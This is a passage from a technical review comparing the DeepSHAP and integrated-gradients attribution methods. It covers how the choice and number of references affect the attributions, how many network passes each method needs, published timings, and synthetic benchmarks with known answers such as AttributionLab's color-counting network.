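| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average of the two rows above | 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| Mean reference (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The averaged attributions account for a rise of 0.5 from the average output on the two references, while those for the mean reference account for a rise of 1. The exact Shapley values for (0, 0) and (2, 0) match the table's, so they also average 1.25 and −0.75. For (1, 0) they are 1.5 and −0.5, so a perfect Shapley algorithm would also give the wrong attributions if it used the mean as its reference.

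In the row for (2, 0), the final ReLU's input is 1 at both points, so the Rescale ratio is 0/0 and DeepLIFT uses the gradient instead. If that ReLU were a separate model in a G-DeepSHAP chain, the ratio would be 0 and the averages would be 0.75 and −0.25. These would still differ from Network B's attributions for the same two references, which are 1.5 and −1.

Copying absent features from a reference creates inputs that may not exist in nature, such as a 74-year-old with the blood pressure of someone aged 25. The alternative is to fill in absent features with values typical of people who share the present ones. Chen and colleagues reject this because it gives credit to features the model never uses if they are correlated with features it does use, and because researchers disagree about how to estimate it. They add that Lundberg and Lee intended to use this alternative in their 2017 paper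 but in effect copied absent features from a reference. The Shapley values that DeepSHAP approximates are defined by mixtures of input and reference, but DeepSHAP runs the network only on the input and the references themselves, all of which can be real cases. IG computes gradients at blends of the input and the reference, such as a double exposure of two photographs.

### Features that match the reference

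Both methods multiply a feature's difference from the reference, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, by another factor. If the difference is zero, the attribution is zero, however large the other factor is. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits IG into this difference and the gradient accumulated along the line. In DeepLIFT, the multiplier replaces the accumulated gradient. The exact Shapley value is also zero in this case, because switching a feature from its reference value to an identical value does nothing. The zero therefore comes from the reference, and a better algorithm would not remove it.

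*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is 0, which would be fatal, IG with an all-zero reference attributes none of the predicted risk to blood sugar, because the reading equals the reference. Similarly, in an image of a killer whale, IG with a black reference gives no attribution to the black parts of the whale.

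Sturmfels and colleagues describe problems with other single references for images. The valid image farthest from the input avoids forcing any pixel's attribution to zero, but it contains a lot of information about the input, so it represents missing information poorly. A blurred copy favors fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbors hardly changes when blurred. A random-noise image matches the input at some pixels by chance, and those pixels get almost no attribution. Averaging over many noise images removes this last problem, but the user then has to choose a distribution instead of an image, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether they have "simply postponed the problem" by doing this.

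Chen and colleagues compared a single black reference with many references on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, using a network that classified 75.56% of test images correctly. They ran DeepSHAP twice on each of three photographs of black objects (a plane, a horse and an ostrich), once with an all-black image as the only reference and once with 1,000 random training images. Then they sorted the pixels into ten bins by brightness and added up the size of the attributions in each bin. The darkest pixels, though numerous, received little of the total with the black reference but a large share with the 1,000 training images. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with IG and with IME, which estimates Shapley values by sampling.

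The replication is the most useful part for comparing the two methods because it shows that the effect comes from the references, not the algorithm. The experiment is weaker evidence that a single reference is biased. It uses three images, chosen for their black subjects, and nobody knows how much credit the dark pixels deserve for the network's output. A black pixel contributes nothing to the difference from a black image, so zero is the correct attribution with a black reference, though few people would want to know a pixel's contribution relative to black.

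Averaging over references can also create zero attributions. For the model f = x with input 1 and references 0 and 2, the attributions are 1 and −1, which average to 0 even though x is the only feature and differs from both references. In a linear model, this happens to every feature whose value equals its mean over the references. Switching from a black image to training images therefore moves the neglected value from black to roughly medium gray. In a deep network the attributions rarely cancel exactly, but a small average can still hide large attributions of opposite sign, which the spread over references would reveal.

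### The references as a choice of question

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues treat the choice of references as part of the question an explanation answers. They trained a network on NHANES I, a US health survey with long-term follow-up, to predict whether a person would die within 15 years. Given one person who died and one who survived, the network assigned the higher risk to the person who died about 87% of the time. They then explained its prediction for an older man, first against 1,000 random people from the training data and then against 1,000 random men over 60.

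With references from the general population, age and sex dominated the explanation, because many of the references were younger or female. With older men as references, sex had no effect, age had a smaller one, and physical activity became much more important. The first explanation shows why this man's predicted risk differs from the average person's, and the second shows why it differs from that of men like him. Chen and colleagues think an epidemiologist would seldom want the first.

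To choose such groups automatically, they sorted the training data into eight clusters by age and sex and compared each person with members of the nearest cluster. They recommend clustering on features that matter but that people cannot change. This may also produce fewer absurd mixtures, since the people in a cluster resemble one another. They checked the method with a removal test on a cluster of 1,137 men aged 62 to 75, replacing each man's highest-ranked features with the cluster's average values and tracking the predicted risk. References from the cluster gave a substantially better ranking than references from the general population. That is close to what one would expect, because the replacement values came from the same cluster. The result confirms that the attributions answer the narrower question, but it is weak evidence about which set of references is better in general.

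The mix of outcomes among the references also matters. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) applies DeepSHAP to intensive-care records and recommends balancing the outcomes among the references. Deaths are rare in such records, so a random set consists mostly of survivors. Balancing may be sensible, but it changes the quantity being explained. If the average predicted risk is 0.09 in a random set and 0.40 in a balanced one, the attributions for a patient with a predicted risk of 0.60 must add up to 0.51 with the random set and 0.20 with the balanced one.

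References close to the input also tend to give steadier results. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) compares random references with references similar to the input, for models that flag unusual electricity use. At a medical clinic, similar references reduced the variability of three kinds of SHAP explanation by about 36%. At a retail store, only one of the methods tested showed a statistically significant reduction. None of these methods was DeepSHAP. Some of the reduction is probably automatic, because a reference near the input leaves a smaller difference to divide among the features, and smaller numbers vary less.

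### How many references are enough

Random sampling adds noise, so two people who explain the same prediction with different random references will get different attributions. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this noise for SHAP's DeepExplainer in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*. They used 44,918 admissions from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records; 3,958 of the admissions ended in death. They trained a network with two hidden layers to predict death from 21 variables such as age, heart rate and sodium. They set aside 13,476 admissions to explain and drew references from the rest. For each of six reference-set sizes between 100 and 1,000, they drew 100 sets and recalculated the attributions with each.

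For each admission and variable, the study computed the variance of the attribution's size over the 100 repeats, then summed the variances over all admissions. For age, the sum fell from 153.31 with 100 references to 22.16 with 500 and 11.21 with 1,000. Averaged over the 13,476 admissions, these totals correspond to a typical standard deviation of about 0.11 with 100 references and 0.03 with 1,000, on a predicted probability between 0 and 1. An error of 0.11 is large enough to change the explanation of many individual predictions.

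Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by their total attribution and compared the rankings from different sets of references. They split each ranking into quarters and used two scores, both of which equal 1 for identical rankings.

| Number of references | Summed variance for age | BLEU score (exact order) | Jaccard score (same quarter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 153.31 | 0.432 | 0.868 |
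| 500 | 22.16 | 0.557 | 0.904 |
| 1,000 | 11.21 | 0.644 | 0.924 |

BLEU, a score borrowed from the evaluation of machine translation, measures how many pairs of neighboring variables match between two rankings. The score for each quarter of the ranking is the fourth root of the fraction of pairs that match, so a quarter in which only one pair in four matches still scores 0.71. An average of 0.644 therefore means that the exact order was still changing a good deal with 1,000 references. The Jaccard score ignores order and measures how far two rankings put the same variables in the same quarter. The table gives the average of each score over the four quarters. On both scores, the top and bottom quarters were mostly steadier than the middle two. With 100 references, a user can be fairly confident about which variables belong near the top, but much less confident about which is fourth and which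 is fifth.

The SHAP manual describes 100 samples as good and 1,000 as very good for estimating the expected values, but the attributions may need more. The manual also states that the variance of these estimates shrinks roughly as 1/√N, but that is the rate for the standard error, the square root of the variance. The variance of an average of N independent samples shrinks as 1/N. Going from 100 references to 1,000 should therefore cut the variance tenfold and the typical error by a factor of about 3.2. In Yuan and colleagues' data, the variance summed over all 21 variables fell about 13-fold, much closer to tenfold than to the 3.2-fold drop implied by the manual, though single variables ranged from 5-fold for heart rate to 23-fold for sodium.

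These figures come from one small network and one hospital's records, so the right number of references could be quite different elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found that 1,000 references gave consistent attributions in their tests, and they suggest checking this by repeating the calculation with new references. Yuan and colleagues advise using as many as the available compute allows, since the computation grows in proportion to the number of references. Consistent attributions can still be inaccurate, because even using the entire training set as references would remove only the sampling noise and not the errors that the Rescale rule makes.

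### Shuffled DNA

In genomics, references can often be made from the input instead of sampled from the training data. The default reference in tangermeme is a dinucleotide shuffle, which rearranges the letters of a DNA sequence but keeps the count of every pair of neighbors. For example, GATTACA can become GACATTA because both contain GA, AT, TT, TA, AC and CA once each. Pair counts matter because cells attach chemical marks to DNA mainly where a C precedes a G. The shuffle preserves such background properties but destroys motifs, the short patterns that proteins bind to, so the attributions show the effect of the letters' arrangement.

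If GACATTA is the only reference for GATTACA, the first, second and seventh positions get zero whatever they do in the model, because the two sequences have the same letters there. In a long sequence with equally common letters, a shuffle matches the original at about a quarter of the positions. The tangermeme tutorial inserts two copies of a known motif into a random sequence of 2,000 letters and runs DeepSHAP on Beluga, a network that predicts protein binding. With a single shuffle, several letters in the second copy get zero, even though the first copy shows that the model responds to the motif. With 2, 5, 20 and 50 shuffles, the attributions for the two copies become more alike, and each additional shuffle makes less difference.

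Using more shuffles averages the zeros with more nonzero values but does not remove them. At any position, about a quarter of the references still contribute nothing to the average, or more if the letter there is common in that sequence. Each sequence also has its own shuffles and hence its own average output to subtract, so the attributions of two sequences are measured from different zero points. When a user compares two outputs of one model, such as the binding of two proteins, the tutorial requires exactly the same shuffles for both. It also warns against interpreting the attributions at positions that the user has left unshuffled, because they are zero by construction.

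An all-zero reference, which encodes no letter at any position, avoids accidental matches, but no DNA molecule looks like that. According to the tutorial, a biologically plausible sequence without the predicted activity would be preferable, but probably no one knows the best choice, partly because "there is not really a clear way to evaluate references".

### Expected gradients

Nothing in the averaging step belongs to DeepSHAP. IG can run against each reference in a set just as DeepLIFT can, and its attributions average in the same way, as they did in the table for network A. The obvious way to do this takes two nested sums, one over references and one over the integration steps on each line. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replaced both with a single random sample and named the result expected gradients:

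EGᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)]

The average is over references x′ drawn at random from the data and values of α drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each draw uses a new reference and one point on the line between that reference and the input, so 200 gradients cover 200 references.

In Network A, a draw with the reference (0, 0) gives (0, 0) if α is below ½, where the final ReLU is off, and (3, −1) if α is above ½. A draw with the reference (2, 0) always gives (1, −1), because the slopes on that line never change. The three outcomes have probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½, and their average is (1.25, −0.75), the same as full IG gives for the two references. But the attributions from any single draw add up to 0 or 2 instead of 0.5. Expected gradients thus has completeness only on average, and if a sum misses its target, the reason may just be too few draws. The choice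 of references adds noise to both methods, and expected gradients also has noise from the choice of points. With a fixed set of references and valid rules for every layer, DeepSHAP's sum is exact.

Erion and colleagues designed the method to penalize a network during training for attributions with undesirable properties, such as abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. Running IG with hundreds of gradients on every training example would have been too slow. One draw per example was enough, because the noise averages out over many training steps. Someone explaining a single prediction needs many draws, because there are no later steps to average out the noise.

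They also compared expected gradients with ordinary IG on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 measures of whether an attribution method finds the important ones. Expected gradients scored higher on 17 of the 18, and the margins were usually around 2%. Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00007, which is the probability of getting 17 or more heads in 18 fair coin tosses. That calculation treats the measures as independent, but they were all computed on the same kind of synthetic data, and most differ only slightly, for example in how a masked feature is filled in. The results are still decent evidence that many references help IG a little on data of this kind.

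Results on photographs are less favorable. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) finds that expected gradients often gives too much importance to irrelevant background. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) argues against weighting references equally, because some yield informative gradients for a given input while others mostly add noise, and a plain average can obscure the useful ones. It proposes weighting each reference by its suitability for the input. This also changes what the attributions explain, since they then add up to the difference from a weighted average output, with different weights for every input.

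*A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (Liu, Chen et al., 2023) uses many references to bring IG closer to the Shapley value. Each reference starts from a baseline and sets none or some of the features to their input values. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), the references are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3), and IG gives attributions of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) respectively. References with no features at their input values get the same total weight as those with one, so (0, 0) counts for half and the other two for a quarter each. The weighted average is (¾, ¼), halfway between plain IG's (1, 0) and the Shapley values (½, ½).

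*FRInGe* (2026) describes the reference as "not a benign implementation detail" in IG and reviews attempts to average, select and weight references. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) also covers methods that optimize the reference itself. A fair comparison of DeepSHAP and IG therefore gives both methods the same references.

### The case for one meaningful reference

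A user can inspect a single reference and check that the model treats it as neutral. The attributions then add up to the difference between two actual outputs, one for the input and one for the reference. An average over a thousand training examples doesn't correspond to any particular case, and it can hide differences among the attributions from individual examples.

Liu and colleagues object that several inputs may be equally neutral. They give the function x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, which is zero at x = 1, 2 and 3, and argue that choosing any one of them as the reference may introduce bias. But with only one feature, completeness makes the attribution equal the change in output from the reference, so all three references give the same answer. The objection applies only with two or more features, where the same total can be divided differently depending on the reference.

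Sometimes the research question determines which reference to use. Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, studied how cells splice RNA, which involves keeping or skipping segments called exons. An all-zero reference makes little sense here, since one of the features is exon length and no exon has length zero. To find what distinguishes exons that brain tissue treats differently from exons that every tissue keeps, they took their references from the second group. They also explained images of a handwritten 5 using the median image of a 3 as the reference. The attributions highlighted the strokes that a 5 has and a 3 lacks, as well as places that must be empty for the digit to be a 5.

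Jha and colleagues kept only the pixels that passed a significance test, between 8% and 20% of the image, and trained new networks to tell a 5 from each of the other digits. These networks lost at most 1.44 percentage points of accuracy compared with networks that had all the pixels. The selected pixels clearly contain the information needed for the task, but the result does not show that the original network relied on them, because the new networks learned from scratch. The procedure also combined the new references with the significance test and, in some versions, with curved paths, so the result does not show how much the references helped on their own. A median 3 is also a kind of average image, so by Chen and colleagues' argument, using it as the reference need not give the same attributions as averaging over many individual 3s.

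Another option is to learn the reference from the model. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values on a DNN?* (2021) does this for Shapley values on CIFAR-10. With all-zero reference values, the attributions fell mainly on the background of the photographs, and with learned values they fell mainly on the objects. The maps from learned values look better to people, but they could be less faithful if the classifier relies on the background, as image classifiers sometimes do.

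## Computing cost in theory and on the clock

### Counting passes

Both methods spend nearly all their computing time running the network forward and then backward, so the simplest way to compare them is to count the inputs that go through it in both directions. IG with one reference and S integration steps requires S such inputs, one for each point on the line between the reference and the input being explained. Checking completeness adds two forward passes, which take little extra time.

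DeepSHAP with R references sends about 2R inputs through the network, because the SHAP and Captum libraries apply the Rescale rule by processing each reference together with a copy of the input. DeepSHAP therefore takes less compute than single-reference IG only if 2R is less than S, so it must use fewer than 25 references against 50-step IG and fewer than 150 against 300-step IG. With 100 references, a number described as good in SHAP's manual, DeepSHAP takes four times as much compute as 50-step IG and two thirds as much as 300-step IG.

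These break-even points compare DeepSHAP with many references to IG with one, so the two methods are measuring different things. If both use the same R references, IG needs R × S inputs, which is S/2 times as many as DeepSHAP. That is about 25 times as many for 50-step IG and 150 times as many for 300-step IG, regardless of the number of references. The table gives the calculated number of inputs needed to explain one output on one example.

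| References | DeepSHAP | IG, 50 steps per reference | IG, 300 steps per reference | Expected gradients, one draw per reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 300 | 1 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 20 |
| 100 | 200 | 5,000 | 30,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 50,000 | 300,000 | 1,000 |

Expected gradients takes more computation than DeepSHAP on network A because its draws are noisier, even though it appears to take the least. At the input (3, 1), with (0, 0) and (2, 0) as equally likely references, the attribution of a has a variance of about 1.19 for a single draw of expected gradients and about 0.06 for a single reference in DeepSHAP. To reach the same variance, expected gradients needs 19 times as many draws as DeepSHAP needs references for a, and three times as many for b. The ratio will differ on other networks.

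Two published tables have misleading entries for the amount of computation these methods need. Sarpong and Commey list expected gradients as the number of steps times the number of samples, but that is the computation for the nested sums that the method was designed to avoid. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists "#steps * #examples" inputs for DeepLiftShap, which has no steps. The entry should be the number of references times the number of examples, doubled to count the copies of the input.

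Software can avoid some of the doubling, because the libraries repeat the same forward pass on the input R times. *ONNXExplainer* (2023), which computes DeepSHAP for networks in the ONNX exchange format, sends only the image being explained through the forward pass. This cuts the memory for that pass by a factor of 2R, while the backward pass needs about as much as before. The references' values must already be available, so the shortcut suits a fixed set of training examples. It would save much less with shuffled DNA, where every input has its own references. IG has no equivalent shortcut, because all its points except the reference change with the input.

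### How many steps IG needs

The break-even points depend on S, and the right S varies between networks. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. For an LSTM translation system, they used 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was highly nonlinear. At 1,000 steps, single-reference IG takes as much computation as DeepSHAP with 500 references.

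The completeness check can show that IG needs more steps, but errors can cancel here too. For f = a² − b², with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the correct attributions are 1 and −1. A single step with the gradient taken at the input gives 2 and −2. Both are twice the correct value, but they sum to 0, which equals the change in f, so the check passes. A more cautious user would also double the number of steps and check whether the individual attributions change.

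The number of steps needed also depends on what the user wants from the attributions. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* tested IG with 50, 100, 300, 700 and 1,000 steps on BERTAgent, a transformer that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. The study measured the completeness gap as a fraction of the difference in output. The gap shrank little beyond about 300 steps, mainly because of the short texts, and the study chose that number.

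The study also measured comprehensiveness (the change in output after deleting the top-ranked words, where higher is better) and sufficiency (the change after keeping only those words, where lower is better). Neither score changed visibly between 50 and 1,000 steps, so the ranking of the words settled long before the total did. The completeness gap was also a poor guide to choosing a reference, because a reference made of "mask" tokens, the model's placeholder for a hidden word, gave the smallest gap but the worst results on both scores.

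In *Strengthening Interpretability*, Singhi and Kumari (2024) varied the number of steps on ten image classifiers with a black reference. One of their measures was the insertion score, which is higher if the probability of the correct class rises quickly as pixels return to the image in order of attribution. The table shows IG's scores on four of the networks.

| Steps | Inception V3 | DenseNet121 | VGG19 | ResNet152V2 |
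|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.111 | 0.107 | 0.054 | 0.172 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.056 | 0.173 |
| 32 | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.057 | 0.176 |
| 64 | 0.133 | 0.127 | 0.058 | 0.181 |
| 128 | 0.135 | 0.127 | 0.058 | 0.197 |

Singhi and Kumari looked most closely at Inception V3 and concluded that each step beyond about 32 adds little. That holds for the first three networks in the table but not for ResNet101V2 and ResNet152V2, whose scores each rose more between 64 and 128 steps than between 8 and 64. For these two, even 128 steps may be too few.

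Some variants of IG need more steps than IG itself. Singhi and Kumari also tested IDGI, which divides the change in output at each step among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients. On Inception V3, its insertion score was 0.195 with 8 steps, 0.382 with 32 and 0.419 with 128. At 128 steps, computing attributions for 33,000 to 39,000 images with one method and one network took about nine hours on a V100 GPU, or roughly 0.9 seconds per image.

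### Measured times with one reference

DeepLIFT's reputation for speed comes from comparisons that use one reference. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues objected that computing IG's integrals accurately adds overhead. According to *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018), DeepLIFT is faster because it has no integral to compute, but it gives up implementation invariance. With one reference, IG needs S/2 times as many passes as DeepLIFT, though the measured difference in speed is usually smaller.

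In the BERTAgent study, IG with 300 steps took 0.4542 seconds per text on a set of very short tweets, and DeepLIFT took 0.0456 seconds. Based on the number of passes, IG should have taken 150 times as long as DeepLIFT, but it took about 10 times as long. This is probably because a GPU can process many short texts at once, and starting each calculation takes the same time for one text as for a hundred. GradientSHAP took 0.0467 seconds, almost the same as DeepLIFT.

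IG took longer but performed better. It beat both DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP on comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all four text datasets (COVID-19 tweets, movie reviews, stories about verbal aggression, and the short tweets), which is why the study used it.

The result is weaker evidence against DeepLIFT as a method than it appears. BERTAgent is a transformer, and the study used Captum, whose documentation warns that its DeepLIFT replaces gradients only for a small set of nonlinearities. The tested attributions therefore probably contained the errors that attention layers cause when the software has no rules for them. The study also tuned IG's reference and number of steps on these texts but ran the other two methods with their default settings. GradientSHAP's default in Captum is only five random draws, so noise alone could explain a poor ranking. The study did not test DeepSHAP with many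 references.

IG could also have been faster here for a user who wanted only the ranking, since 50 steps ranked the words as well as 300. If the time fell in proportion to the steps, IG would have taken about 0.08 seconds, less than twice as long as DeepLIFT.

Timings on larger language models point the same way. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports the average time to explain a movie review:

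| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.63 s | 0.80 s |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 s | 1.35 s |
| IG | 6.45 s | 9.05 s |

DeepLIFT took 1.5 to 1.7 times as long as a single gradient, close to the factor of two expected from the number of passes. IG took 10 or 11 times as long, so either it ran few steps or the GPU handled several of them at once. DeepLIFT's speed advantage over IG varies more on image classifiers. In six settings that *DeepFaith* (2025) timed, DeepLIFT took 3.6 to 15.4 milliseconds per image and IG took 49 to 111, which was 3 to 22 times as long as DeepLIFT in the same setting.

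In one comparison, IG was faster than a version of DeepSHAP only because IG ran just 5 steps, a quarter of the lowest number that Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient. *DeepCSHAP* (Eilers and Jiang, 2024) adapted DeepSHAP to networks that compute with complex numbers, which suit data such as radar signals. On a small classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST, the adapted method took 132 milliseconds per image and IG took 22.6. On a larger network for radar images, the times were 380 and 302 milliseconds.

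IG took almost exactly five times as long as a single gradient on both networks, so its time should grow in proportion to the number of steps. With 50 steps it would take about 0.23 seconds on the digits and 3 seconds on the radar images, longer than DeepCSHAP on both. DeepCSHAP takes as long as about 29 IG steps on the digit network and 6 on the radar network. Part of the overhead comes from the complex-valued chain rule, which uses two multipliers for each unit instead of one. The digit classifier also has max-pooling layers, and DeepCSHAP's rule for these layers takes time proportional to the square of the number of values compared.

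### Measured times with many references

The most useful timings of DeepSHAP itself come from genomics. *fastISM* (Nair, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2020) ran DeepSHAP with 10 shuffled references and IG with 50 steps from an all-zero reference on three networks that read DNA. DeepSHAP takes 20 passes and IG takes 50, so DeepSHAP should be 2.5 times faster. In practice it was 1.3 to 2.5 times faster. The table gives the paper's times in seconds per 100 sequences. The last column, calculated from those times, is the number of references at which DeepSHAP would take as long as IG if its time grows in proportion to the number of references.

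| Network and sequence length | IG | DeepSHAP | References for equal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basset, 1,000 letters | 2.34 | 1.75 | 13 |
| Basset, 2,000 letters | 4.61 | 3.03 | 15 |
| Factorized Basset, 1,000 letters | 4.82 | 2.64 | 18 |
| Factorized Basset, 2,000 letters | 9.47 | 4.63 | 20 |
| BPNet, 1,000 letters | 4,399 | 1,743 | 25 |
| BPNet, 2,000 letters | 12,440 | 6,427 | 19 |

The theoretical break-even point of 25 references is therefore about right for BPNet with the shorter sequences and too high in the other cases. On the two Basset networks, IG took only slightly longer than 50 separate gradients would. DeepSHAP took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long as 20 gradients, so each of its passes takes longer than an ordinary one. This makes sense, since the software also has to compute a ratio at every nonlinear unit.

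With hundreds of references, DeepSHAP becomes slower than IG. *AGOP-IxG* timed both methods on one GPU, using a small network with 20 input features and three classes. For 1,000 test examples, DeepExplainer with 200 references took about 33 seconds, and IG with 50 steps took about 2 seconds. At those rates, explaining a million decisions a day would take about nine hours with DeepSHAP and 33 minutes with IG.

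DeepSHAP again used many references and IG only one. Based on the pass counts of 400 inputs for DeepSHAP and 50 for IG, DeepSHAP should have been 8 times slower, but it was almost 17 times slower. A probable reason is that DeepExplainer computes attributions for every class by default, while *AGOP-IxG* used only those for the predicted class. If the software repeated the whole calculation for each of the three classes, it processed 1,200 inputs, or 24 times as many as IG. With the same 200 references, IG would have needed 10,000 inputs per example and taken over six minutes at the measured rate.

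The amount of computation also influences how many references people use. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression and brain recordings, used DeepSHAP to explain 4,000 recordings and limited the references to 40 per recording, partly to keep the computation manageable. This required processing 320,000 inputs. Using 1,000 references would have required 8 million, while 50-step IG with one reference would have required 200,000.

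### Several outputs

Both methods need a separate backward pass for each output because each gradient is computed for a single output. The forward pass is the same for all outputs, so software can reuse it if there is enough memory. SHAP's DeepExplainer explains all outputs by default, but its `ranked_outputs` setting can restrict it to the top few, which avoids most of the computation for a classifier with a thousand classes.

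The BPNet times in the table are long because Nair and colleagues ran DeepSHAP and IG once per output. BPNet predicts a value for every position in the DNA sequence as well as a total, so a sequence of 1,000 letters has 1,001 outputs. With this many outputs, mutating the DNA directly is faster. Trying all three alternative letters at every position takes 3,000 forward passes, and each pass shows the effect on every output at once. This took 46 seconds per 100 sequences, or 29 with Nair and colleagues' faster algorithm, compared with 1,743 for DeepSHAP and 4,399 for IG. With only one output, the advantage disappears. On Basset, ordinary mutation took 27 seconds and DeepSHAP less than 2. Like single deletions, single mutations miss the contributions of letters that can stand in for each other.

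Users who don't need a separate explanation for every output can often explain the sum of the outputs instead. Because both methods are linear, a single run on the sum of BPNet's outputs gives the sum of the separate attributions and takes about as much computation as explaining one output. The result shows what raised the overall prediction, but not what raised it at a particular position.

### Memory and batching

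A backward pass uses values from the forward pass, so the GPU has to store those values for every input in a batch. IG's memory use therefore grows with the number of steps it runs at once, and DeepSHAP's grows with the number of references. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which take up about 0.6 megabytes at four bytes each. *Captum* (2020), the paper that presents the library, describes an IG run with 2,990 steps on one such image. Holding all 2,990 copies of the image at once would take 1.8 gigabytes, not counting the values the network computes from them.

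Neither method has to run all its passes in one batch. Captum splits IG's points into smaller groups, runs the groups one after another and adds up the results. For DeepSHAP, tangermeme's *deep_lift_shap* processes 32 input-reference pairs at a time by default. If one DNA sequence has more references than fit in a batch, the function spreads them over several batches and averages at the end, which gives the same result as a single large batch. Splitting the work doesn't change the number of passes, but it can make them slower by leaving part of the GPU idle.

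Batch size may explain some of the variation in published IG timings. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports 1.6 milliseconds per IG step for the image network ResNet101 on an A100 GPU with a batch size of 64. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), a variant of IG with 200 steps and a batch size of 1 took about 1.2 seconds per image, or 6 milliseconds per step. The networks and hardware may account for part of this gap. Time rose roughly in proportion to the number of steps in the second study, where a method that averaged 2,040 steps took about 12 seconds per image.

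*MambaLIFT* (2026) extends DeepLIFT to VMamba, a family of image networks, and was slower than the methods it was compared with, including IG. The paper attributes this to its software's use of 64-bit arithmetic, which is slow on most consumer GPUs, and a separate backward pass for each reference. A faster implementation could change that ranking without changing the attribution rule.

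## Tests where the right answer is known

The correct attributions for an ordinary trained network aren't known, so researchers build tasks in which they decide in advance which features matter. For example, they might generate data whose labels depend on five of twenty features, train a network on it, and check whether an attribution method picks out the five. Researchers can run a similar test on real genetic data, because laboratory work has identified some of the DNA variants that change a gene's activity.

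A network trained on artificial data may not solve the task as intended. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell two images apart, each with one shape in the center and a smaller one near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, even when shown only the edge shapes, but did no better than guessing when shown only the center shapes. A faithful attribution would therefore assign no relevance to the center, and a test that counted both shapes as relevant would give it a lower score.

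Setting the network's weights by hand removes this doubt, but hand-built networks may not behave like trained ones. On an *XAI-Units* task in which one feature cancels another, DeepLIFT and IG both had a mean squared error of about 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.06 on a trained one, perhaps because training spreads the cancellation over many units. Zhang and colleagues treat their test as a sanity check. Failing it shows that a method is not reliable on every network of that type, but a method that passes may still fail on other networks.

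### A network that counts colors

The main task in *AttributionLab* is to find the most common color in an image. Each image has four patches, each with its own color, on a dark gray (20, 20, 20) background. Every pixel inside a patch has a 50% chance of taking the patch's color and otherwise matches the background.

The network first checks each pixel's red, green and blue values with detectors made of ReLUs. For whole numbers, ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the result for i = N from that for i = N − 1 gives 1 only if x equals N. Convolutional layers then count the pixels of each color, and a softmax turns the four counts into probabilities. An extra pixel of the winning color raises that color's probability and an extra pixel of any other patch color lowers it, so the right answer is 1 for pixels of the winning color, −1 for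 pixels of the other three patch colors and 0 for the background.

Zhang and colleagues also added channels that switch on wherever a pixel has a color the network was not built for, such as black. These channels feed into the counts through random weights, to imitate the erratic behavior of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs.

To score a method, they scale its attributions to lie between −1 and 1, dividing the positive ones by the largest positive value and the negative ones by the size of the most negative value. With aⱼ for the scaled attribution of pixel j and gⱼ for the right answer, they compute

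precision = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|aⱼ|

recall = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|gⱼ|

Precision is the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is high only if all the relevant pixels get attributions near the maximum. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a method passes if its F1 is at least 0.5. The score penalizes uneven attributions heavily. If one of ten relevant pixels gets 1, the other nine get 0.1 and the background gets 0, precision is 1 but recall is 0.19, so F1 is 0.32 and the method fails.

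Zhang and colleagues calculate the scores first ignoring signs, then comparing positive attributions with the winning color's pixels, and then comparing negative attributions with the other colors' pixels. Suppose the right answers for four pixels are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and a method gives 1, −1, 1 and −1. Its F1 is 1 if signs are ignored, but 0.5 for the positive attributions alone, because only one of the two positive attributions is on a pixel of the winning color.

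DeepSHAP passed when signs were ignored but failed when positive and negative contributions were tested separately. It found the pixels that mattered but did not reliably show whether they raised or lowered the output. A lender using it could therefore mistake a feature that hurt an applicant for one that helped. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when explaining the trained network VGG16's output for a photograph. DeepSHAP gave opposite signs to neighboring pixels of similar color, although the right answer for that photograph is unknown.

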